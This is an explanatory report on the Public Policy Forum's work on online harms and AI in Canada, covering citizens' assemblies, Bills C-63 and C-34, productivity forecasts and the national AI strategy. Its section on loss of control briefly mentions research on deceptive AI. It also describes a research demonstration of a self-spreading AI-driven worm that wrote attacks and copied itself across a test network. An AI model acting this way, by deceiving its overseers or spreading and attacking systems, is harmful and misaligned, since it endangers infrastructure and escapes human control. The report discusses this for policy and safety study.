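The 2021 assembly had 42 members and considered a narrower question, whether people who knowingly spread disinformation online to cause harm should face legal penalties or other consequences. The members thought they should. The Public Policy Forum's *Canadian Citizens’ Assembly on Democratic Expression* (2022), published in January, contains their 27 recommendations, including an e-court, a public education centre and a professional body to uphold ethical standards among software developers. The members also wanted accredited researchers to get information on how algorithms work, which the Commission recommended in more detail four months later.

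Their most severe proposal was to amend the Criminal Code to make it a crime to conspire with others to create disinformation campaigns that significantly harm the public interest. Parliament would define disinformation. One member, James Davies, objected that anyone acting alone would escape prosecution, and thought the requirement to prove significant harm would already exclude trivial cases.

Davies was right about people acting alone, but widening the offence would have added to a constitutional problem. In *Zundel*, Beverley McLachlin wrote the Supreme Court's majority judgment striking down the false-news law, which also depended on harm to "a public interest". An offence limited to organised campaigns would be easier to defend, though Parliament would still need to define disinformation precisely.

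Of the 2022 assembly's 45 members, 39 had already served on one of the earlier two. The other six had volunteered before but had not been selected. This gave Canadian Heritage a well-informed group at short notice, but one less typical of the public, since every member had now volunteered twice. The department asked them whether risk assessments by platforms would work, whether this approach protected expression and privacy, which companies it should cover, and whether some content needed stricter rules.

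After five days in Ottawa and shorter online sessions, the members made 43 recommendations on online harms and human rights, published in September 2022. They accepted the risk-based approach and proposed a 24-hour removal deadline for child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, because these are easier to judge. Platforms would deal with illegal hate speech, incitement and terrorist content in order of potential harm and reach. The members also wanted the government to consider making company directors liable for failures to act responsibly. As a last resort, the regulator could stop a service from operating in Canada.

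The Public Policy Forum report on this assembly includes varied minority statements. Fauzia Bajwa warned that large technology companies might capture the regulator. Melanie Watson thought the group had neglected Canadian content and electronic waste, and Bob Barclay contributed a poem about discovering that his computer has an off button.

Every member endorsed the final report in all three years, partly because the groups kept revising their drafts to reach consensus. This agreement is good evidence of what people can accept after hearing the arguments, and San Juan's statement shows that they can accept giving up something important. But it doesn't show that a measure will work. The 2020 and 2022 assemblies, for example, wanted platforms to label bots, although the Digital Democracy Project had already found that outsiders couldn't identify them reliably. Platforms may do better with their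 own data, but the members couldn't test that.

### The 2021 proposal and a new group of advisers

On 29 July 2021, six months after the Commission's first report, the federal government published its own proposal. It covered terrorist content, incitement to violence, hate speech, child sexual exploitation and intimate images shared without consent. Platforms would have had 24 hours to deal with content that users flagged. They would also have had to look for harmful content themselves and report some of it to the police or the intelligence service. A Digital Safety Commissioner would have enforced the rules, and a Digital Recourse Council would have ruled on disputed posts.

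The council resembled the Commission's e-tribunal, but the deadline was the kind of rule the Commission had advised against in work the government had helped pay for.

Civil liberties groups and academics shared the Commission's worry about over-removal, and warned that monitoring would intrude on users' privacy. They also feared that automatic reports to the police would harm minorities most, though the proposal was partly meant to protect them. Critics also objected that the proposal set the same deadline for images of child abuse, which moderators can usually recognise, and hate speech, which often depends on context. Canadian Heritage acknowledged much of this criticism in a February 2022 summary.

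The department then appointed its 12 expert advisers, including Owen and Krishnamurthy from the second Commission, and Heidi Tworek, whose argument for a public tribunal the Commission had used. Emily Laidlaw, a University of Calgary law professor who co-chaired the group, told the 2022 assembly that the advisers preferred an approach based on assessing risks.

Owen spoke to that assembly too. By then he had worked with both Commissions and the government's expert group, and had briefed two of the three assemblies. PPF's ideas could plausibly have reached government through him. Because he was involved with these bodies, their support for similar rules should not count as several independent endorsements.

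### Bill C-63

Justice minister Arif Virani introduced Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act, on 26 February 2024. The government reused much of Part 1, which dealt with platforms, in Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026.

| | The Commission | Bill C-63 (2024) | Bill C-34 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Take reasonable measures against harm, with details in a later code | Reduce users' exposure to seven defined kinds of harmful content; protect children | Nearly the same seven kinds and similar duties, with added rules for AI chatbots |
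| Regulator | Independent, with power to audit and fine | A Digital Safety Commission; fines up to $10 million or 6 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater | A Digital Safety Commission with compliance orders and fines |
| Removal within 24 hours | Credible and imminent threats to safety | Content that sexually victimises a child or revictimises a survivor, and intimate content shared without consent | The same two kinds |
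| Data access | Three levels, with researchers choosing the data they need | Accredited researchers, for data listed in platforms' safety plans | Accredited researchers, for data referenced in safety plans |
| Tribunal | An e-tribunal for disputes over posts | No e-tribunal; the regulator hears complaints about the two removable kinds | Again no e-tribunal; the regulator hears complaints after users have tried the platform |

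C-63 partly addressed Jaffer's complaint about vagueness, because Parliament itself would have approved the seven categories. They were broader than the criminal speech McLachlin wanted to start with, and included content used to bully a child. The bill also provided for an ombudsperson to support users, which the 2022 assembly had requested. The assembly's members had heard a similar proposal from Evan Balgord of the Canadian Anti-Hate Network three days before they presented their report.

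Neither bill would have helped Dana Roy much. A threat against an adult is not one of the two kinds of content a platform must remove within 24 hours, and no tribunal would hear a complaint about the insults. Roy could flag the posts, block the person who wrote them and call the police.

The strongest objections to C-63 concerned its other parts, which would have created a hate crime offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment and allowed judges to restrict people if someone reasonably feared they would commit a hate offence. These parts would also have revived Section 13 of the Canadian Human Rights Act, a step the Commission had been reluctant to endorse. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association objected to the penalties and to the new regulator's investigative powers, and warned that people would avoid lawful but controversial speech.

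The government replied that its definition of hatred followed Supreme Court decisions and excluded speech that merely offended or expressed dislike. It added that life imprisonment was only a maximum and that an attorney general would have to approve any request for restrictions. These safeguards would have limited what courts could do, but would not have spared people the cost and worry of answering a human rights complaint that later failed.

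In December 2024 Virani said the government would split Bill C-63 so that the platform rules could move ahead separately. But Prime Minister Trudeau prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025, which ended the bill before it reached committee.

### Bill C-34 and AI chatbots

The government tried again on 10 June 2026 with Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. According to OpenMedia's *The Safe Social Media Act needs major fixes* (2026), the bill repeats much of Part 1 of C-63 but could cover more services, including gaming and cloud storage. The summary in the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) contains nothing like C-63's hate crime provisions or its revival of Section 13.

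C-34 would require operators of AI chatbots to reduce the risk that a chatbot produces harmful content, poses as a human or a licensed professional, or uses manipulative techniques to keep people talking. If a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone, the service would have to interrupt the conversation, direct the user to available help and provide human interaction. The regulator would issue guidelines on when to notify the federal police, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

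Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but thought its effectiveness would depend on the details (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026).

The other big addition is a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, with exemptions for services that the regulator considers safe enough for children. None of PPF's three assemblies had asked for this, although the 2022 members wanted to end targeted advertising and content for people under 16. Australia is a more likely source. It had enacted the world's first such ban only months earlier, according to Reuters' *Canada introduces legislation to ban social media for children under 16* (2026).

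The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* lists assemblies on democratic expression, without naming PPF, among the consultations that "informed the proposed approach". It also lists expert workshops, public consultations and assemblies on protecting young people online.

The clearest sign of PPF's influence is the phrase "duty to act responsibly". The Commission used it in January 2021 and it appears in both bills, whereas British discussions of online safety usually refer to a duty of care. Setting a deadline for only two kinds of content also closely matches the 2022 assembly's recommendation. But the government's expert advisers had also treated the worst content separately, and the government presents C-34 as consistent with British, European and Australian law. PPF probably helped to make this approach familiar in Ottawa, but there is no record that any particular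 provision depended on its work.

Some of the Commission's old problems have returned with the bill. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, estimated in *Regulator First, Rules Later* (2026) that the bill leaves roughly 50 key decisions to cabinet and a regulator that does not yet exist. When asked what a platform would have to do to earn an exemption from the age limit, Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, said the regulator would write those guidelines. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) reports that one MP defended leaving so much to regulation by saying the alternative was a 1,500-page bill. Jaffer had objected to the same approach in 2021.

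The age limit may take effect before the regulator is ready to grant exemptions. Laidlaw advised the House of Commons heritage committee to delay the limit until the regulator can review platforms' safety plans, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The delay would reduce the number of people who have to prove their age with identification or a face scan. Schuler recounted in *OpenMedia to CHPC* that OpenMedia also asked the committee to reconsider the age checks, make the regulator more independent and require safety plans to protect users' rights.

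The Conservatives object mainly to the definition of hatred and want the stricter criminal standard of "intense and extreme" hate. The government replies that C-34 would not jail anyone or require platforms to remove hate speech. As a witness, Owen asked Conservative MPs whether he had a Charter right to receive amplified information. His question is a good argument for letting a regulator ask platforms to stop promoting hateful posts, but it answers the worry about censorship less fully, since the threat of fines could still lead companies to delete posts instead of ranking them lower.

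As of 5 December 2026, the committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year. Miller said he was open to changes. Because the Liberals hold a majority, he will largely decide which ones pass.

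## Reports, member events and commentary on artificial intelligence

PPF took up digital platforms because of their effects on news and democracy, but it has approached AI mainly as a way to make Canada more productive. *Industrial Revolutionary* (Nicholson, 2024), PPF's main report on AI, makes that case. Peter Nicholson, a PPF Fellow, was the founding president of the Council of Canadian Academies, which runs expert panels on science for policymakers, and had been a senior policy adviser in the Prime Minister's Office. He called the report a scene-setter and left detailed recommendations to later PPF work.

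### Nicholson's argument

Canada's output per person, adjusted for inflation, grew from $56,610 in 2013 to $58,840 in 2023, or 0.4 percent a year. Nicholson blames the slow growth mainly on labour productivity, the value of what people produce per hour of work. Output per person equals output per worker multiplied by the share of people who work. That share tends to fall as a population ages, so growth has to come from productivity. In Canada, the United States and western Europe, productivity grew by about 4 percent a year just after the Second World War. That growth has slowed ever since, apart from a revival in North America in the 1990s, when businesses adopted computers.

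He gives four causes. Services now make up about 80 percent of the economy and are harder to automate than factories. Education levels have stopped rising as they once did, regulation has piled up, and technologies such as the electric motor no longer improve much. The last problem is partly arithmetic, because steady growth requires larger gains each year, while a maturing technology usually yields smaller ones. An economy that produces 100 units an hour must add three to grow by 3 percent. After 25 years at that rate, it produces 209 and must add more than six.

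Economists call an invention a "general-purpose technology" if it has uses across the economy and leads to many further inventions, as the steam engine did. Nicholson argues that AI is one, and that it is "the only technology, existing or on the horizon" that could reverse the slowdown. He expects it to automate parts of service work, improve teaching and, above all, speed up research.

AI can speed up people's work or do tasks in their place. Suppose ten clerks process 1,000 insurance claims a day, and AI lets eight of them do the same work. Output per clerk rises by 25 percent. But if the other two stay unemployed, the country produces no more than before. It gets richer only when they produce something else, so the argument depends on displaced workers finding new jobs.

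Nicholson thinks AI will affect total employment no differently from past technologies, because new jobs have always replaced the ones lost. Farming employed about 35 percent of Canadian workers in the first decade of the twentieth century and 1.3 percent in 2023, and other industries absorbed the displaced workers. Yet he also writes that AI has "no precedent in the history of technology" because it amplifies and often mimics the human mind. If so, the shift out of farming is weaker evidence about AI's effect on jobs than he suggests.

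The forecasts he cites vary widely. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI would add almost 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for ten years after widespread adoption, with a range of 0.3 to 2.9. Economists at TD Bank estimated 0.5 to 0.7 points for Canada. The Centre for the Study of Living Standards (2025) puts productivity growth in Canadian business at 0.8 percent a year from 2000 to 2024, against 3.7 percent from 1947 to 1973. TD's estimate would close about a fifth of the gap between those two periods, a valuable gain but well short of a new industrial revolution.

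### Risks, rules and an industrial strategy

Besides jobs, Nicholson considers two risks that could delay or reduce the benefits. One is weak competition. By one estimate, Google spent almost US$200 million to train a single model in 2023, and few companies can afford that. He suggests fair access to cloud computing, support for open-source models and publicly funded computing power.

The other is that people won't trust AI products. Here he would mostly extend existing laws on product liability, consumer protection and discrimination, with more testing where more is at stake. For instance, a system that reads X-rays should first be shown to be at least as good as the human standard, while many lower-stakes products could be left to the market. Companies would have to tell customers when AI was a significant part of a product.

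The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was still before Parliament when Nicholson wrote. It would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, somewhat like the European Union's AI Act but more flexibly. He thought its delay was unfortunate. AIDA died a few weeks later, in January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended Bill C-27, which contained it.

His case for an industrial strategy starts from the gap between AI investment and AI use in Canada. The country attracted almost US$11 billion in private AI investment in the ten years to 2023, the fifth-largest total in the world. But in a survey of more than 13,000 Canadian businesses, only 14 percent used generative AI or were about to, and almost three-quarters weren't considering it. He therefore wants consistent rules across provinces and countries, support for a few sectors with high potential, such as electricity and health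 care, and a government that uses AI itself and buys early from Canadian suppliers. "Canada is probably going to have to focus," he told The Logic, a business news site. He picked sectors for their size and strategic position, but did not estimate the return on public money in each.

### Have the gains arrived?

Nicholson concludes that AI will bring Canada a new era of productivity growth, and leaves only the path and the timing open. His forecast is hard to prove wrong because it has no date, but there is now some evidence of Canada's progress so far.

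Only about 12 percent of Canadian businesses use AI, and most of those report little change in employment, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), an economic policy think tank. *Waiting for Takeoff*, an earlier study of Canadian firms by The Dais, urged caution about short-term gains. In April 2026, Statistics Canada researchers reported "no statistically significant direct association" between adopting AI and productivity.

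That result doesn't show that AI has no effect. Few firms have adopted it, many of them recently, and a study can easily miss a small or late gain. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, pointed out that the history of general-purpose technologies also suggests a delay. Factories got the most from electricity only after they had rearranged their work around it. The C.D. Howe Institute's *From Hype to Output* likewise favours policies that encourage firms to experiment and eventually rethink their operations around AI.

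Evidence from the United States is more encouraging. Business productivity there grew by 2.6 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, up from an average of 1 percent in the decade before the pandemic. TD Economics notes that the country leads in adopting AI and investing in computing, but that AI does not explain all of the improvement.

So Nicholson's mechanism is still plausible, but the gains for Canada are only a forecast. The 12 percent figure covers the year to mid-2025, before the much more capable AI agents of 2026, so it probably understates what firms could now do with the technology. It is still a fair guide to how slowly Canadian firms adopt it.

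### The case for going slower

The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, used the Statistics Canada finding in *Think Twice* (July 2026), a long critique of the push to adopt AI. *Think Twice* cites Nicholson's report as an example of the promises Canadians hear. The centre's concerns include workplace surveillance, the energy data centres use, the effect of AI on learning, and the power of a few American companies.

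The Centre wants governments to apply the precautionary principle by slowing the development of AI systems or pausing their adoption until there is "conclusive evidence" that they are safe and effective in a given setting. Nicholson also wants rigorous testing where the stakes are high, so they disagree largely about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. He fears that late adopters will fall permanently behind, while the Centre fears that existing harms will continue for the sake of benefits that may never come.

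The Centre's standard of conclusive proof could rule out the trials needed to provide that proof. CHARTWatch, a system used at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, monitors patients and warns staff when one is about to deteriorate. After the hospital began using it, unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26 percent, according to a study that the federal government cites. Researchers could get that result only because the hospital used the system on real patients. The Centre accepts that finding out where AI is useful takes some experimentation. Its argument is stronger against deploying a system widely before anyone has measured the results.

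The Centre is more convincing when it questions whether AI adoption is inevitable. Nicholson is right that the world cannot "un-learn" AI, but that doesn't settle how quickly a Canadian school or immigration office should use it. The Centre also calls language models "inherently illogical" and says they struggle with reasoning, which poorly describes the models available in July 2026. It cites a Statistics Canada finding that 89 percent of firms using AI in 2025 saw no change in employment, which gives little support to fears of mass job losses or to hopes of rapid transformation.

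### A members' panel on regulation

PPF held a member event on AI and productivity soon after AIDA died. PPF's *How to make AI work for Canada* (2025) reports that the panel thought Canada's lack of AI rules slows adoption because companies don't know what they will have to comply with. Panellists favoured rules that are stricter for riskier systems, as in Europe, and consistent across jurisdictions. They also wanted clear terminology that industry could use. One panellist warned that AI tends to help less skilled workers but can slow down highly skilled ones if employers introduce it badly.

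A business-minded audience heard a case for regulation, but the write-up can't show how widely businesses share that view. PPF named no speakers, did not say how many there were, and recorded no disagreement. Deloitte's Future of Canada Centre supported the event, and Deloitte sells advice on both adopting AI and complying with rules.

The Human Technology Institute's *AI, Productivity, and Australia's Choice of Regulatory Framework* (2025) offers some support for the panel's claim, arguing that unclear rules delay adoption and may distort investment. But Canadian firms mostly give other reasons for not using AI. Among those that don't use it, 78 percent told Statistics Canada that they didn't see how it would benefit their goods or services. The businesses in Nicholson's survey mentioned a lack of skills, cost and data privacy. Clearer law might ease the worry about privacy, but it won't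 lead firms that see no use for AI to buy it.

The government drew a different lesson from AIDA. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in 2025, warned that it may have "over-indexed" on regulating AI (Geist, 2025).

### Manjengwa on the national strategy

The Prime Minister launched Canada's national AI strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). It followed more than 11,000 public submissions and advice from a 28-member task force. The government promises free AI training, a public supercomputer and money for Canadian AI companies, and expects AI to help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031. To regulate AI, it relies mainly on new privacy and online safety laws and has not proposed a successor to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA).

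Eight days later PPF published *Six key takeaways from Canada’s AI strategy* (Manjengwa, 2026), by the data scientist Shingai Manjengwa, one of its Fellows. She welcomed the strategy but questioned its priorities. The views are her own. She leads AI education at Mila, a Montreal research institute that the strategy funds, and PPF disclosed this at the top of the article. Mila could benefit from the extra money she recommends for safety research and training.

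Her main figures match the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), with some qualifications.

| Subject | Manjengwa's figures | What the strategy contains |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | $50 million of more than $2.3 billion, or roughly 2 percent | $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute; no overall total, but the new items add up to about $2.36 billion |
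| Schools | 3,000 of more than 420,000 educators, or less than 1 percent | Training for more than 3,000 educators, double the previous level; a separate $30 million program also serves young people and their teachers |
| Business adoption | From 12 to 60 percent by 2034 | The same target |

The $2.3 billion total comes from press coverage. CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026), a republished *Globe and Mail* article, describes the money as new spending.

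#### Safety and training

Manjengwa argues that companies have reasons to pay for data centres and even training, but that safety research may depend on government. This is a better argument than the 2 percent figure, because computing power costs far more than research, so a small share of the budget could still be enough for research. She also notes that Britain launched its safety institute with £100 million, more than three times Canada's $50 million, but Canada's money expands an existing institute, so the two sums aren't strictly comparable. Hemmadi and Osman (2026) called Canada's commitment a "small boost" in *Canada’s new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth*.

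Manjengwa points out that one charity, Digital Moment, has already trained more than 34,000 educators in digital skills and AI. The two programs are hard to compare without knowing how long each course lasts. But even a very good course for 3,000 teachers would leave more than 99 percent of Canada's teachers untrained, and she is right that the target looks small beside the government's promise of AI literacy for all.

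#### The adoption target

The 60 percent target is very ambitious. To reach it, the share of businesses using AI would have to rise by more than five percentage points a year from mid-2025, while firms' own plans for the following year implied a rise of 2.5 points. About 69 percent of businesses see no benefit in AI. Even if every other business adopted it, the government would need to persuade about two in five of these.

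The target may be easier to reach on paper because the strategy also describes it as businesses having "adopted AI tools". That could mean much less than using AI to produce goods or services, which is what the 12 percent figure counts. Estimates for small and medium-sized firms already differ in this way. According to the strategy, about 8 percent have adopted AI, while a federal development bank found that 30 percent use generative tools, as Hemmadi and Osman reported. An office where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot might count under one definition but not the other.

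Manjengwa asks for regular public reporting on how AI affects productivity, wages and employment. The government has promised to track these effects through Statistics Canada, but it hasn't said how often it will publish the results. She also thinks job losses get too little attention in the strategy, and wants displaced workers trained for care work, skilled trades and other fields with labour shortages.

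#### European rules

Manjengwa wants Canada to build on European rules instead of writing its own from scratch. Canada's market is too small to make foreign companies follow a separate standard, so the burden would fall on Canadian firms. Nicholson and the 2025 panel also favoured rules that match those elsewhere.

The drawback is that the European rules are still changing. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives reported that European legislators have been negotiating delays to parts of the AI Act, which also exempts military and national security uses. Canada could adopt the Act's approach to risk without waiting for every deadline, but it would still have to decide what to do about the exemptions.

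#### Loss of control

PPF has examined productivity and business adoption at length. It has discussed the possible loss of control over advanced AI only in commentary, mainly Manjengwa's. Nicholson mentioned existential risks in passing but focused on economic risks.

Manjengwa writes that if people lose control of AI agents with access to critical infrastructure, "nothing else in the strategy will matter". She cites research on deceptive AI and developers' warnings about systems that can build their successors. Her most concrete example is a computer worm that researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute built as a demonstration. The worm used a free AI model to study each target, write an attack and copy itself, and compromised nearly three-quarters of a test network in a week.

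The experiment is good evidence that AI can make cyberattacks more adaptable, but weaker evidence about loss of control, because the researchers built the worm to spread. Manjengwa calls for more research funding, regulation and international cooperation, but the article is too short to cover which systems need limits or who should be able to shut them down.

### The podcast and PPF's own use of AI

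PPF interviewed Solomon on its podcast, WONK, a week after the launch. The interview, *Evan Solomon on the promise and perils of AI* (2026), covers adoption, safeguards and working with the United States, and carries a notice that guests' views are not PPF's. PPF filed both the interview and Manjengwa's article under a project called Build Big Talent. That name fits her emphasis on skills better than her warnings about safety. PPF's president, Inez Jabalpurwala, has also discussed with Andrew Nevin of the Center for BrainHealth how people can thrive alongside AI.

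The Public Policy Forum's *Generative AI Use Policy* requires staff to review any AI-assisted work before publication and to protect members' confidential information. PPF promises to disclose when and how AI helped produce a major publication, but not a minor one, so a short article without a notice may still have involved AI.

### Owen's alternative

The work that most directly applies the Commission's ideas to AI came from outside PPF, from Taylor Owen, who had served on the second Commission. He joined the government's AI task force and published his advice, *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, through his McGill centre in January 2026. Owen starts from public distrust and argues that if technical fixes don't make AI trustworthy, people need institutions that can hold AI companies to account.

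Owen thinks Canada can begin regulating AI without a general law like AIDA. He would revive the Online Harms Act, extend its duty to act responsibly to AI services, and let the regulator audit their algorithms. Chatbots would need procedures for users in crisis. A revised privacy law would let people move or delete their data. Much of this follows the Commission's 2022 report, but covers chatbots as well as social media.

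Nicholson also wanted audits and testing, but mainly so that people would trust AI enough to use it. Owen gives more weight to protecting people who already use it. The government has since moved closer to Owen's position. Bill C-34 covers chatbots, and together with a new privacy bill it would create a single digital regulator, according to Audible's *Canada's AI minister to Big Tech*. Owen was one of 28 advisers, however, and the government could also build on its own earlier online harms bill.

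Owen's approach has the advantage of using powers that officials and Parliament have studied for years. It suits companies that run public chatbots, because the regulator can inspect the service and order changes. It would do less about the kind of attack Manjengwa described, in which someone downloads a free model and runs it privately, because the regulator would have no service to inspect.
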